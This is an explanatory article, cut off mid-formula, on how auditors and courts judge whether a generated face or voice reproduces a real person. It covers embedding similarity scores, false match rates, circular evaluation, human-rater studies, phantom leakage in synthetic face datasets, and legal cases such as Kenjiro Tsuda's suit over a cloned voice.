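# Measuring whether a generated output reproduces an identifiable individual

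## What would it mean for a generated output to reproduce an identifiable person?

Generative models produce new images, sound or text after learning from a large collection of existing examples, called training data. Some of their output looks or sounds like a real person. This can happen by accident, because there are billions of faces and voices in the world and a realistic invented one is likely to resemble somebody's. It can also happen because the model learned a particular person's face or voice and reproduces it. Auditors and courts need a way to tell the two apart. The usual methods come from face and speaker recognition and from research on what models memorize. Forensic examiners have worked for decades on determining whether two samples come from the same person, but forensic science has so far contributed little to these methods.

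A recent dispute in Japan shows how people can disagree about whether a generated voice reproduces a real person's. Between July 2024 and September 2025, an anonymous TikTok account posted 188 videos about urban legends and the occult, narrated in a deep male voice. Viewers often remarked on how much the narrator sounded like the voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda, according to the Associated Press' *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (2026). Tsuda, best known as Kento Nanami in the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen*, sued TikTok in November 2025 to have the videos removed, alleging that someone had used AI to imitate his voice. The account had more than 210,000 followers, and Tsuda's lawyers put its income at ¥500,000 to ¥750,000 a month, according to Tech Times UK's *Jujutsu Kaisen Star's Voice Allegedly Cloned for 188 TikTok Videos* (2026). TikTok replied that this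 was a "generic male voice", that any likeness was subjective, and that the uploader had trained the AI on a friend's voice.

Those are two separate defenses. One is that the narrator doesn't sound like Tsuda in any way that matters, and the other is that Tsuda's recordings had nothing to do with how the narrator sounds. The second could be true even if every listener heard Tsuda. If the friend has a similar voice, an AI trained on the friend would sound like Tsuda without being trained on any of Tsuda's speech.

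### Resemblance, derivation and copying

Three questions tend to run together in such disputes:

- Resemblance: does the output look or sound like person X?
- Derivation: did the model derive it from X's data?
- Copying: does it copy one particular recording of X, such as a single photograph or audio clip?

Identity leakage occurs when a generative model's output reproduces the identity of a real person whose data went into the model. The output must both resemble the person and derive from their data. Leakage can occur through copying, but a model can also reproduce a person's face in a pose that was never photographed.

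A generated face can resemble a real person by chance. Suppose a face generator produces a picture that looks just like a bus driver in Lisbon whose photograph was never in the training data. His friends would be sure it was him, but the resemblance is a coincidence. No test of the image alone can show this, because the evidence is in the training data.

*NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a user asks for a celebrity by name, using 1,269 public figures from Wikipedia and four image generators, two from the Stable Diffusion XL family and two from the Flux family. The prompt "Jodie Foster" produces a recognizable Jodie Foster, while "Jolie Fuster", a made-up name a few letters away, produces a plausible but invented woman. That contrast is better evidence of derivation than the likeness alone. If the face appears when the user types the name and disappears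 when the name changes slightly, the model has linked the name to the face, and it can only have done so from data about her. The generators also tended to reproduce famous people more closely, with a moderate correlation of 0.36 to 0.53, depending on the generator, between likeness and Wikipedia page views (on a log scale). For obscure names, the models mostly make up a face from whatever the name suggests about sex and ethnicity.

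Alper and colleagues treat a high likeness to the real photograph as identity memorization, meaning that the model has stored that person's appearance and can output it. This is a reasonable shortcut for famous names. But they measure only resemblance, and their conclusion that the output derives from the real person depends on the name in the prompt.

The inference is much weaker without a name. Suppose a model is trained on a nurse's portrait scraped from a hospital's staff page, and a user who asks for "a friendly nurse" gets her face. By construction, the output both resembles her and derives from her portrait, so this is identity leakage. But the user doesn't know who she is, and an auditor would need to already have her photograph and think to compare it with the output. Copying is also hard to separate from derivation here. If the training data contained only one picture of her, the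 model could have learned her face only from that picture, and an output that shows her may be close to a copy of it.

In voice cloning from a reference clip, the user uploads a few seconds of someone speaking and types a sentence. The system computes a description of the speaker from the clip and produces the sentence in that voice. The speaker need not have been in the training data, so a membership inference test, which estimates whether a given record or person was in a model's training data, could correctly give a negative result even when the output is an excellent imitation. The voice still comes from the speaker's data, but that data was supplied at the time of use, by the user and not the developer. Any claim about whether an output derives from a person's data therefore has to specify when the data was supplied.

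| Case | Resembles X? | Derived from X's data? | Copies one recording of X? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance look-alike | Yes | No | No |
| Celebrity produced by name | Yes | Yes, from training data | Usually not |
| Private person's face, no name in the prompt | Yes, to people who know them | Yes, from training data | Sometimes |
| Voice cloned from a reference clip | Yes | Yes, from the clip supplied at the time of use | No, the words are new |

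A model may also copy a training photograph without producing much resemblance to the person in it, for example by reproducing the pose, lighting and background but changing the face.

This makes TikTok's explanation of the friend's voice look less complete. Developers of voice tools commonly train a base model on many speakers and then adapt it to one. If that happened here, "trained on a friend" would describe only the adaptation. The base model might still have learned from anime soundtracks, and the uploader might well not know. Anyone is unlikely to find out now, because the data appears to be gone. *【速報】声が「パブリシティ権」の保護対象と認める判決*, a report by the Japanese broadcaster TBS NEWS DIG, says the uploader deleted the account around the end of May 2026 and TikTok told the court that its servers had automatically erased the data about a month later.

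### Embeddings, scores and error rates

Most automated tests of resemblance use recognition models, the kind of software that unlocks a phone or verifies a caller. Engineers train such a model on many samples from many people until it can turn each face or voice into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that samples from the same person are closer together than samples from different people. The tests use the distances between embeddings, since the individual numbers have no simple meaning such as "nose length".

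A similarity score is a number for how close two embeddings are. The usual choice is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The score is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and it can go as low as −1. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the score is 0.96. For a = (3, 4) and c = (−4, 3), the top is 0, so the score is 0. Alper and colleagues used this measure to score their likenesses. They generated four images for each name, computed embeddings with a face recognition model called ArcFace, and averaged the four cosine scores between the generated faces and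 the person's Wikipedia photograph.

To turn a score into a decision, engineers pick a threshold and count every score above it as a match. They choose the threshold by testing the recognition model on pairs of samples whose origins are known. A same-person pair is two samples from one person, and a different-person pair is two samples from two people; biometrics papers call these mated and non-mated pairs. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs that score above the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs that score below it.

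If the threshold is 0.4 and 10 of 10,000 different-person pairs score above it, the false match rate (FMR) is 0.1%. If 30 of 1,000 same-person pairs score below it, the false non-match rate (FNMR) is 3%. Raising the threshold to 0.5 cannot increase the FMR or reduce the FNMR. The right threshold depends on the purpose. A bank worried about impostors will want a high one, while an auditor looking for leaked faces will want a low one, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer faces.

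A score measures only resemblance, so a generated face that scores 0.7 against a photograph of X gets that score whether or not X was in the training data. Both error rates describe pairs in which each sample came from a real person. A generated face is not a recording of any real person, so strictly speaking it cannot form a same-person pair.

### What legal definitions pick out

Lawmakers did not have cosines in mind, and different bodies of law aim at different targets.

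In the European Union, the first question is whether the output is personal data. Article 4(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to "an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if someone can pick them out directly or indirectly, for instance by name or by factors specific to their physical identity. The test in Recital 26 covers all the means that the holder of the data or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, given the cost, time and technology available.

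For an output, this mainly depends on whether it resembles someone closely enough for others to identify them with reasonable effort. The nurse's portrait carries no name, but her colleagues would recognize her, and a face-search website might find her staff page in seconds. As such tools get cheaper, more unnamed faces become identifiable. Chance look-alikes are harder to classify. An invented face could lead a searcher to the Lisbon bus driver, but it is doubtful that the face "relates to" him. If it did, every realistic invented face would be the personal data of any stranger it happened to resemble, which seems hard to accept.

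Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024 by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addresses when a model trained on personal data is itself anonymous and so falls outside the GDPR. For a model to qualify, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators are to judge both against the means reasonably likely to be used, as in Recital 26. Under the opinion, a model built to give out personal data, such as one fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to mimic that voice, cannot count as anonymous.

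This is a derivation test because it covers only people whose data was used to develop the model. It excludes the bus driver and the speaker in the reference clip, although whoever uploads the clip may have duties under the GDPR for that use. Copying a training photograph is clear evidence that a model has failed the test, but a model can also fail without copying one.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. It defines an "identifiable individual" as someone who appears in the image in whole or in part and whose face, likeness or other distinguishing characteristic, such as a birthmark, is displayed. The Act covers an AI-made image if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish it from an authentic depiction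 of that individual. The test is therefore resemblance and realism, regardless of what the model learned from. It is arguable whether someone "appears" in an image that resembles them only by chance. In practice, the makers of these images often start from a photograph of the victim, so most real cases are closer to the cloned voice than to the bus driver.

The right of publicity is the oldest of these protections and the loosest about what counts as a person's identity. It lets people control the commercial use of their name, image, voice and other recognizable traits. In the United States it is state law, and 35 states recognized it as of 2020, according to *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026). A plaintiff usually has to prove that the defendant exploited their identity for commercial gain without their consent, and that this harmed them. Two older cases in Rijo's account show that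 a claim need not depend on copied data. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court held that Ford and its advertising agency had appropriated Bette Midler's identity by hiring a backup singer to imitate her, although they had copied no recording of her voice. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), the same court let the game-show host Vanna White sue over an advertisement that showed a robot in a blonde wig beside a letter board. A face recognition model would find no face to compare with hers, but viewers recognized her from the wig and the board. One judge in that case, Alex Kozinski, warned that the right had grown too broad.

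Publicity law, then, is about whether the public recognizes someone, and a similar face or voice is only one way that can happen. *Is This Real?*, an overview by the law firm Wiley Rein, applies the same right to AI replicas and notes that they can often violate it. Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act goes further, covering simulated as well as real voices. It also extends liability to people who distribute technology whose primary purpose is reproducing an identifiable person's voice or likeness without authorization. This liability depends on a tool's purpose, which none of the three questions quite captures, though evidence about derivation would help to prove it.

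The Tokyo District Court dismissed Tsuda's claim on September 30, 2026, because the account had closed and there was nothing left to take down. But it also held, for the first time in Japan, that publicity rights can protect a voice. Japan has no statute on these rights. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) explains that they come from judges, and that the Supreme Court recognized them for names and portraits in 2012. The Tokyo court extended them to voices by analogy. "The human voice is symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait," said the presiding judge, Aya Takahashi, according to a court document quoted by the Associated Press. According to the summary in KAI-YOU's *声優 津田健次郎の生成AI訴訟、東京地裁が棄却* (2026), the protection applies only if the voice has the power to attract customers and the unauthorized user obviously intends to exploit that appeal.

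Reports differ on what the court decided. The Associated Press reports that the judge used the word "infringement" for unauthorized use of Tsuda's own voice. Tech Times UK and The Tokyo Ticker report that the court did not decide whether these videos infringed his rights. Most likely, the judge was stating a rule and did not need to apply it because the videos were gone. The court also did not find that the narrator was a clone of Tsuda.

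The rule as stated does not require the AI to have learned from the actor's recordings. If that is the whole rule, the friend's voice would not be a complete answer even if the story were true. It might still matter to intention, because someone who recorded a friend and never thought of Tsuda was not exploiting Tsuda's appeal. But the account was called "Nanami", like Tsuda's best-known character, and its profile picture reportedly resembled a character he had voiced. A voice similarity score would not measure this evidence, which would probably matter more to a judge than a difference of a few hundredths in cosine similarity.

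In a larger American case, musicians have brought a proposed class action in federal court in Massachusetts against Suno, whose app generates songs from written prompts. According to The Tokyo Ticker, they allege that a prompt containing a musician's name yields music, written descriptions and cover images reminiscent of that musician, in breach of publicity rights under the laws of more than a dozen states. Suno answered that a prompt is the user's act, that its system replaces artists' names with descriptions of genre, that its training data has no field for the artist's name, and that nobody can own a style. On November 24, 2026, the plaintiffs amended their complaint and added 16 more acts, including The Chicks. The next day the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss "in light of the amended complaint". That ruling was procedural, and no court has yet decided whether Suno did anything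 wrong.

The two sides are largely arguing about different questions. The musicians' claim is about recognition, while Suno's points about genre descriptions and missing name fields concern how the system connects a name to a sound, which is closer to derivation. The amended complaint makes this difference clearer by targeting Suno's v6 model. Suno says it trained v6 only on licensed music, and the plaintiffs say the model still imitates named artists. Both statements could be true. A record label can license recordings on which an artist sings, so licensed training data can include the artist's voice even if the artist never agreed to be imitated. Even if the voice was absent from the data, a recognizable imitation would still be a problem under the reasoning in *Midler*. The dispute over "Sky", a ChatGPT voice that OpenAI halted in 2024 after the actor Scarlett Johansson called it "eerily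 similar" to her own, raises a similar issue. How a plaintiff would prove any of this, and which expert evidence a judge would admit, are separate questions.

### Faces, voices and text

Nearly all the similarity tests, and most of the relevant forensic work, concern faces and voices. Text raises the same three questions, but the difficulties are different. A name can identify someone directly, but people share names, so a paragraph about "John Smith" may need to mention an employer or a street before it identifies anyone. Copying is much easier to check than with a face, because an auditor with access to the training data can search for the exact words, and a model does not produce a long, unusual passage by chance. Short facts are harder to assess, because a model that guesses a stranger's birth year will sometimes be right with no record of that person, and a false statement about a named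 person can still be personal data about them. Writing style is the closest equivalent in text to a face or a voice, and analysts of disputed authorship compute features from documents and compare them much as recognition models compare embeddings. But people write differently in emails and contracts, and a competent parodist can imitate someone else's style, so a stylistic match is weaker evidence of identity than a good photograph.

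## What does a face or voice similarity score measure?

Alper and colleagues scored their celebrity likenesses with ArcFace, a face recognizer that developers of face generators also commonly use to check their own work. The score's meaning depends on the recognizer's training. Engineers train it to sort photographs by person, which is related to judging likeness but is a different task.

### How a recognizer learns to separate people

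*ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) trains a neural network to classify photographs by person, using a fixed list of people. One of its training sets has 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people. Software aligns each face using five points on it and crops the photograph to 112 by 112 pixels. The network then turns the crop into an embedding of 512 numbers. A final layer, the classifier, holds another 512 numbers for each person, which act as a kind of center for that person's photographs. The classifier assigns a photograph to the person whose center makes the smallest angle with the photograph's embedding.

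Training adjusts the network and the centers little by little to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the classifier is wrong. For one photograph of person y, the ArcFace loss is:

L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_(j≠y) e^(s·cos θ_j) ) ]

- θ_y is the angle between the photograph's embedding and the center of the right person, and θ_j is the angle to the center of a wrong person j.
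- The fraction works like the probability that the classifier gives to the right person. The −log makes the loss close to 0 when that probability is close to 1, and large when it is close to 0.
- s is a scaling factor, set to 64. Cosines only run from −1 to 1, so without scaling the right person could never stand out against 85,000 alternatives.
- m is the angular margin, set to 0.5 radians, or about 29°. It makes the right answer look worse than it is, so the network has to get the photograph closer to the right center than a bare win would require.

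Suppose a photograph lies 60° from the right person's center and 80° from the nearest wrong one. Without the margin, the right person scores 64 × 0.5 = 32 and the wrong person scores 64 × 0.17 = 11. The probability assigned to the right person is then almost 1, so training has almost nothing left to correct. With the margin, the 60° counts as about 89°, and the right person's score drops to 1.5. The wrong person now scores higher, so the loss is large, and it stays substantial until the photograph is within about 51° of the right person's center.

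After training, engineers discard the classifier and keep the network, which can compute an embedding for any face, including faces of people who were never on the list. If two people on the list look alike to a viewer, training still pushes the embeddings of their photographs apart until there is a clear gap between them.

Speaker recognition developed in much the same way. Early speaker embeddings, called i-vectors, came from a statistical model that used no speaker labels (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*). Their successors, x-vectors, came from a network trained to classify recordings by speaker, without a margin. Speech researchers then adopted the ArcFace loss, usually calling it AAM-Softmax. *On Training Targets and Activation Functions for Deep Representation Learning* (2022), for example, uses the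 same formula. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, tested six speaker models trained on speaker labels, four of which used this loss. A second family of methods compares recordings with each other instead of with the centers. In the prototypical loss, for example, a recording has to lie closer to the average of its own speaker's other recordings than to any other speaker's average.

### How developers grade generators

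Identity-preserving generators use a photograph of someone to show that person in a new scene. The likeness is intended, but an auditor could use the same similarity measures to look for unintended likenesses.

The simplest measure is the average score. Zheng (2026), in *When Few Steps Are Enough*, made 84 images of 28 people with a slow version of a generator and the same number with a fast one. The average ArcFace similarity to the reference photograph was 0.587 for the slow version and 0.615 for the fast one, which Zheng counts as an improvement. But an average doesn't show how much the scores vary. Four images that score 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 have the same average as four that all score 0.6.

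The identity match rate, the share of outputs that score at or above a threshold, distinguishes these two cases. At a threshold of 0.6, the first set has a match rate of 50% and the second 100%. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026) reports this rate over a range of thresholds for about 300 people. The systems it compares had similar match rates at lenient thresholds, but the differences grew above 0.6. Ren, Zhang and Xia work for Phota Labs, which makes the system that performed best.

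Both measures can be high for a bad reason: the generator may simply paste in the reference photograph. The copy-paste measure checks for this by using a second photograph of the same person, one that the generator never received. Yuan (2026), in *AnyPhoto*, reports it for 16 generators. It is close to 1 for an output identical to the reference photograph and close to −1 for one identical to the second photograph. Yuan's values are close to what this calculation gives:

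copy-paste ≈ (angle to second photo − angle to reference photo) / (angle between the two photos)

Outputs from the generator InstantID had an average similarity of 0.734 to the reference and 0.464 to the second photograph, or angles of 43° and 62°. The two real photographs had an average similarity of 0.521, or 59°. The formula gives a copy-paste value of 0.33 from these averages, and Yuan reports 0.337. Outputs from another generator, WithAnyone, were almost as close to the second photograph (0.460) but much less close to the reference (0.578), with a copy-paste value of 0.144. The two generators capture the person about equally well, although InstantID looks far better when judged by average similarity to the reference.

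Yuan also tested different versions of AnyPhoto to see what each component contributed. The version with the highest similarity to the reference, 0.836, also copied the reference most. When asked for a line drawing, it left the face looking like a pasted photograph.

For an auditor, this measure comes closest to separating copying from derivation. An output that is much closer to one training photograph than to other pictures of the same person is probably a copy. The comparison requires a second photograph of that person, which may not exist for a private individual.

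### Why 0.6 can be high or low

A raw score can't be interpreted without knowing what real pairs score under the same conditions. In Yuan's single-person test, two real photographs of one person averaged 0.521. *MYSTIQUE* (Cheng, Hyde and colleagues, 2026) compared a real photograph of each person with 24 others and got 0.677. A generated face that scores 0.6 would therefore score higher than an ordinary second photograph in Yuan's test but lower than one in *MYSTIQUE*.

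When Zheng reduced the generator's identity signal to a quarter of its strength, the similarity fell to between 0.05 and 0.08. This is roughly how an unrelated face might score, but it doesn't replace scores from real pairs of different people. An auditor needs the full distribution of scores for both same-person and different-person pairs, because the false match rate and the false non-match rate depend on how much the two distributions overlap.

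The way of averaging also changes the scale. Ren and colleagues average the embeddings of a person's photographs, then compare each output with that average. Suppose a person has ten photographs whose embeddings have length 1 and a cosine of 0.52 with each other. Their average has a length of only about 0.75, because the differences between photographs partly cancel out. Another real photograph of the person, with a cosine of 0.52 to each of the ten, then scores 0.52 / 0.75 = 0.69 against the average, which is 0.17 higher than its score against any single photograph.

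The reference pairs also have to resemble the image being tested. With OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Ren and colleagues found an average similarity of about 0.71 for larger faces and 0.56 for faces less than a tenth of the image's height. A threshold set on studio portraits would miss many people in the background of a group scene.

### Circular evaluation

Developers often use the recognizer to train the generator. They add a loss term equal to 1 minus the cosine similarity between the output's embedding and the reference's, so the generator learns to raise the score. If they then grade the output with the same recognizer, part of the result only shows that this training worked.

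Shchekotov, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Latent Diffusion Distillation for One-Step Identity Swapping*, measured the size of this effect for face swapping, which puts one person's face on another person's picture. They scored three systems with three ArcFace recognizers, which differ in their training photographs and network design. An asterisk marks the recognizer that the developers used in training.

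| System | MS1M recognizer | Glint360K recognizer | WebFace recognizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFace | 0.64* | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| InfoSwap | 0.58* | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| ALADDIN (their own) | 0.53 | 0.51* | 0.48 |

REFace leads in the first column, which earlier papers had used for their comparisons, and comes last in the other two. Different scales could explain some of the drop in its score, but ALADDIN's scores barely change, so most of the drop probably comes from the circularity.

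The remedy is a held-out recognizer, one that played no part in building the generator. Shchekotov and colleagues use the WebFace recognizer. A held-out recognizer needs its own threshold. *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* (2026), a study of how to make a face generator forget particular people, confirmed its main trend with a second recognizer, AdaFace, using a threshold calibrated separately to a false match rate of 1%.

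Circularity does less harm when developers use the recognizer only to pick the best candidates. In *One Image Is Enough* (2026), selecting material with ArcFace raised the resulting videos' ArcFace score from 0.690 to 0.731. Selecting with a different recognizer still raised it to 0.724, so most of the gain did not depend on using the same recognizer for selection and scoring.

A held-out recognizer can still miss the same flaws as the first one. When Shchekotov and colleagues weakened the part of training that keeps images realistic, the held-out recognizer's score rose from 0.48 to 0.52, while the faces developed severe visual artifacts. *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (2025) describes a similar problem in video, where training on face similarity alone produced stiff faces with little expression.

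The same circularity could also occur in reverse during an audit. If a developer blocks every output that a face recognizer scores above 0.5 against a training photograph, an auditor using the same recognizer will find no scores above 0.5, even if a viewer would recognize the person in some of the remaining outputs.

### Drawings, children and covered faces

Recognizers learn from photographs, so a low score for a drawing may reflect the drawing style rather than a lost likeness. Zheng calls ArcFace imperfect under strong stylization. But in Zheng's test, anime drawings of ten people averaged 0.589, about the same as photographic images from the same generator. Either the drawings kept the likeness or the generator kept photographic detail that a human artist would have dropped, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

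Children are likely to be harder to match correctly than adults. In one of Deng and colleagues' tests, ArcFace judged 99.5% of pairs correctly on a standard benchmark but only 95.2% on one with large age gaps, about ten times as many errors. A child's face changes far more in five years than an adult's does. Large training collections also draw heavily on celebrity photographs, which presumably show few children, and a network trained on few children may fail to tell them apart. Zheng tested only adults, so those averages can't be applied to children. An auditor who suspects that a model has leaked a child's face should build reference pairs from children of similar age.

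Sunglasses, a mask or a hand hide some of the features the recognizer uses, so a low score may mean only that too little of the face is visible. Sometimes the software finds no face at all and the image drops out of the average, which can raise the average for a generator whose worst faces are undetectable. *One Image Is Enough* avoids this by fixing the set of frames in advance and giving every recognizer the same crops.

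### Microphones and speaking style

Speaker embeddings carry information about the recording as well as the speaker. In their review *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that systems that perform very well when test conditions match can perform much worse when they don't. The similarity score may be too high for two strangers recorded over the same phone line, or too low for one person recorded in a studio and in a car.

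A person's voice also varies. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that mental effort raises pitch and loudness, that illness and tiredness change the voice, and that Queen Elizabeth II's vowels shifted substantially between the 1950s and the late 1960s. They argue that there is no good evidence for a stable "voiceprint" unique to each person.

Voice similarity scores barely reflect some of the traits that make a voice recognizable. Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, found that widely used speaker embeddings mainly capture timbre and pitch range and neglect rhythm. A clone that matches a speaker's timbre but not their rhythm could therefore score well and still sound wrong to someone who knows the speaker.

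### Do people agree with the scores?

For faces, the clearest disagreement between similarity scores and human raters comes from Cheng and colleagues. In their test, InSwapper, a widely used face-swapping tool, scored 0.715, higher than a real photograph of the person being reproduced. Their own system scored 0.601. But raters who saw both results beside photographs of that person picked the lower-scoring one as the better likeness in 98% of trials. InSwapper had kept most of the jawline of the person being replaced, and face shape has little effect on recognition scores.

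The developers were testing their own system, and the raters agreed with each other only modestly (a kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The image they chose was usually also the one they judged more realistic, so some may have been rewarding picture quality. These problems probably don't fully explain the 98% result.

In *AlignFace*, Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026) trained a measure on human choices instead, asking 78 people which of two edited versions of a face looked more like the original. The proportions of the face and the height of the forehead affected these choices much more than mouth size or lip color. Huang and colleagues warn that a recognizer could understate a privacy risk by scoring two faces as different when people would still find them similar. That fits how the ArcFace loss works, but the raters compared edits of a single face, which is easier than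 deciding whether two pictures show the same person.

It also matters whether raters know the person, because a stranger can miss the small details that make a face wrong. For this reason, Ren and colleagues used only raters who knew the person, or the person themselves. But they asked for one overall preference covering likeness, image quality and how closely the image followed the prompt, so the result doesn't isolate likeness.

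There is much more evidence on voices. Tang and Groh collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on 9,800 pairs of recordings of 100 American public figures. When one recording was someone's real voice and the other was a clone of it, listeners wrongly heard two different people in 41% of responses. They made the same mistake with two real recordings of one speaker in 31% of responses, so the 41% doesn't only reflect failures of cloning. They also judged two different speakers of the same sex, accent group and age bracket to be the same person in 26% of responses.

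The speaker model that best predicted these judgments explained 61% of the variation that any model could explain. Other models recognized speakers more accurately, as measured by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. Four had rates below 2%, compared with 12% for this model.

Chen and colleagues found the same thing in a more controlled way. They trained speaker models under 35 combinations of design and loss function, and compared the scores with listeners' ratings of how similar different speakers sounded. A model's error rate was almost uncorrelated with its agreement with listeners (0.07). The loss function mattered far more. One network had the same error rate of 1.47% when trained with AAM-Softmax and with a prototypical loss, but its correlation with listeners was 0.11 with the first and 0.41 with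 the second.

When Tang and Groh looked only at pairs of different speakers, the four AAM-Softmax models had correlations of 0.34 to 0.39 with listeners' judgments, against 0.54 for the best model. These models do nearly as well as the best one in the overall results because those include same-speaker pairs, which the loss is good at separating from the rest. A margin-trained recognizer is thus a reasonable tool for judging whether two recordings share a speaker, but a poor one for judging how much two people sound alike. Both questions come up in a dispute like Tsuda's, where one side says the voice belongs to a similar-sounding friend.

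Tang and Groh fitted the relation between similarity score and listener response on real recordings, then applied it to clones and blended voices. For all eleven models they tested, listeners heard high-scoring synthetic pairs as one person less often than the fit predicted. Nearly all the synthetic voices came from one commercial system, so the gap may be larger or smaller for other systems. But an auditor who calibrates only on real recordings is likely to overestimate how many listeners would mistake a high-scoring clone for the person.

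## Does a match above the threshold show that a real person has leaked?

Researchers generate large collections of invented faces, called synthetic datasets, so that they can train face recognizers without scraping photographs of real people. But most of the generators themselves learned from scraped photographs. If the invented faces turn out to be those same people, the synthetic dataset hasn't protected anyone. The usual check has four steps:

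1. Compute embeddings for the generated faces and for the real photographs.
2. Choose a threshold at which the recognizer has a known false match rate (FMR) on pairs of real photographs.
3. For each generated face, find the real photograph with the highest similarity score.
4. Count the generated faces whose best score is above the threshold.

A match above the threshold means much less in an audit of generated faces than it does when unlocking a phone. A phone compares a face only with its owner's, whereas an auditor compares each generated face with hundreds of thousands of photographs and keeps the best score. Researchers still read the percentage of generated faces that match as the amount of identity leakage, reasoning that a generated face seems too close to a real one if it would unlock that person's phone at the same threshold.

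### Early tests

In 2021, Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn, in *This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!*, tried a simpler comparison without the search. They used StyleGAN2, a generator that Nvidia had trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 portraits from Flickr. They paired real portraits with each other and with generated faces, and scored the pairs with five face recognizers. They reasoned that if a real and a generated face were closer on average than two real faces, identity information must have passed from the training data into the output. With ArcFace and SphereFace, the real and generated faces were closer. With two other recognizers they were slightly further apart, and with a commercial one there was no significant difference. Accuracy doesn't explain why the results differed, because ArcFace and SphereFace ranked second and fourth of the five on a separate set of real photographs.

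At an ArcFace threshold where 0.1% of pairs of real faces matched, pairs with a generated face matched 6.6 times as often. Tinsley and colleagues concluded that people in the training data are falsely matched more often than people outside it. But the real faces in both kinds of pair came from the training data, so the experiment didn't compare these groups. They also used a StyleGAN2 setting that keeps generated faces nearer the average, and an average face is probably closer to everyone's, whether or not they were in the training data.

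In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) compared every image in six synthetic datasets with every photograph in the corresponding training data. For almost every generated image, the closest photograph scored above a threshold set at a false match rate of 0.01%. On the usual reading, where a score above the threshold means that two images show the same person, almost every generated image would show a real person from the training data.

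The researchers didn't treat every match above the threshold as a leak. They examined the 1,500 highest-scoring pairs for each dataset and found many that weren't evidence of one. Some pairs showed young children, whom both recognizers and people find hard to tell apart. In others, the generated image contained no face, or the two faces didn't look like the same person. The researchers presented a pair as a leak only when several observers all agreed. They still found convincing examples in all six datasets, including DCFace, whose developers had already removed faces that scored too close to a training photograph. Leakage does happen, but the scores couldn't measure its extent.

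Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025) reported similar bad matches in *Beyond Real Faces*. When they searched CASIA-WebFace, a collection of 494,000 celebrity photographs, the same picture of someone in a face mask appeared among the closest matches for seven synthetic datasets. Seven generators are unlikely to have leaked the same person, and it is more likely that the recognizer gives malformed or partly hidden faces embeddings close to that picture's.

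### Matches with photographs the generator never saw

In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (October 2026), Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues added the control that the earlier tests lacked. They compared the faces in nine synthetic datasets with the photographs used to build each generator and with collections not used to build it, where a sound test should find almost no leakage. They used five recognizers, separately and with their scores averaged, and set each threshold at an FMR of 0.1% on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), an old benchmark of news photographs.

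The table gives the share of generated images above the threshold for four of the nine datasets, based on the averaged scores. An asterisk marks collections used to build the dataset.

| Synthetic dataset | CASIA-WebFace | CelebA | FFHQ | WebFace4M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | 100%* | 19.7% | 25.1% | 100%* |
| HyperFace | 100% | 8.8%* | 42.4%* | 100%* |
| IDNet | 100%* | 33.7% | 23.1% | 100% |
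| SynMulti-PIE | 100% | 15.4% | 62.7%* | 100% |

All nine datasets scored 100% for leakage against both CASIA-WebFace and WebFace4M, whether or not those photographs were used to make them. Borsukiewicz and colleagues call this phantom leakage. The generator behind SynMulti-PIE was trained only on FFHQ, yet the test measured more leakage from CASIA-WebFace and WebFace4M than from FFHQ.

The result depends heavily on the recognizer. When HyperFace images were compared with CelebA, the share matching above the threshold was 0.3% with one recognizer, 57.4% with another and 97.4% with a third. HyperFace's generator learned from CelebA, so some real leakage is possible. But two developers using different recognizers could test the same images, and one could report almost no leakage while the other reported almost total leakage.

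The percentages carry some information. All six datasets that drew on FFHQ scored higher against it than the three that didn't, though the lowest of the six scored 26.2% and the highest of the three scored 25.1%. But the two datasets that used CelebA scored the lowest of the nine against it, the opposite of what leakage would produce.

With one recognizer, the closest photographs of different people within CASIA-WebFace also scored above the threshold, and they were even more similar than the closest CemiFace images. A match above the threshold therefore does not by itself show that a real person has leaked.

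### The arithmetic of many comparisons

Suppose a generated face shows nobody in a collection of N photographs. The chance that a single comparison avoids a false match is 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all N avoid one is (1 − FMR)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore:

1 − (1 − FMR)^N

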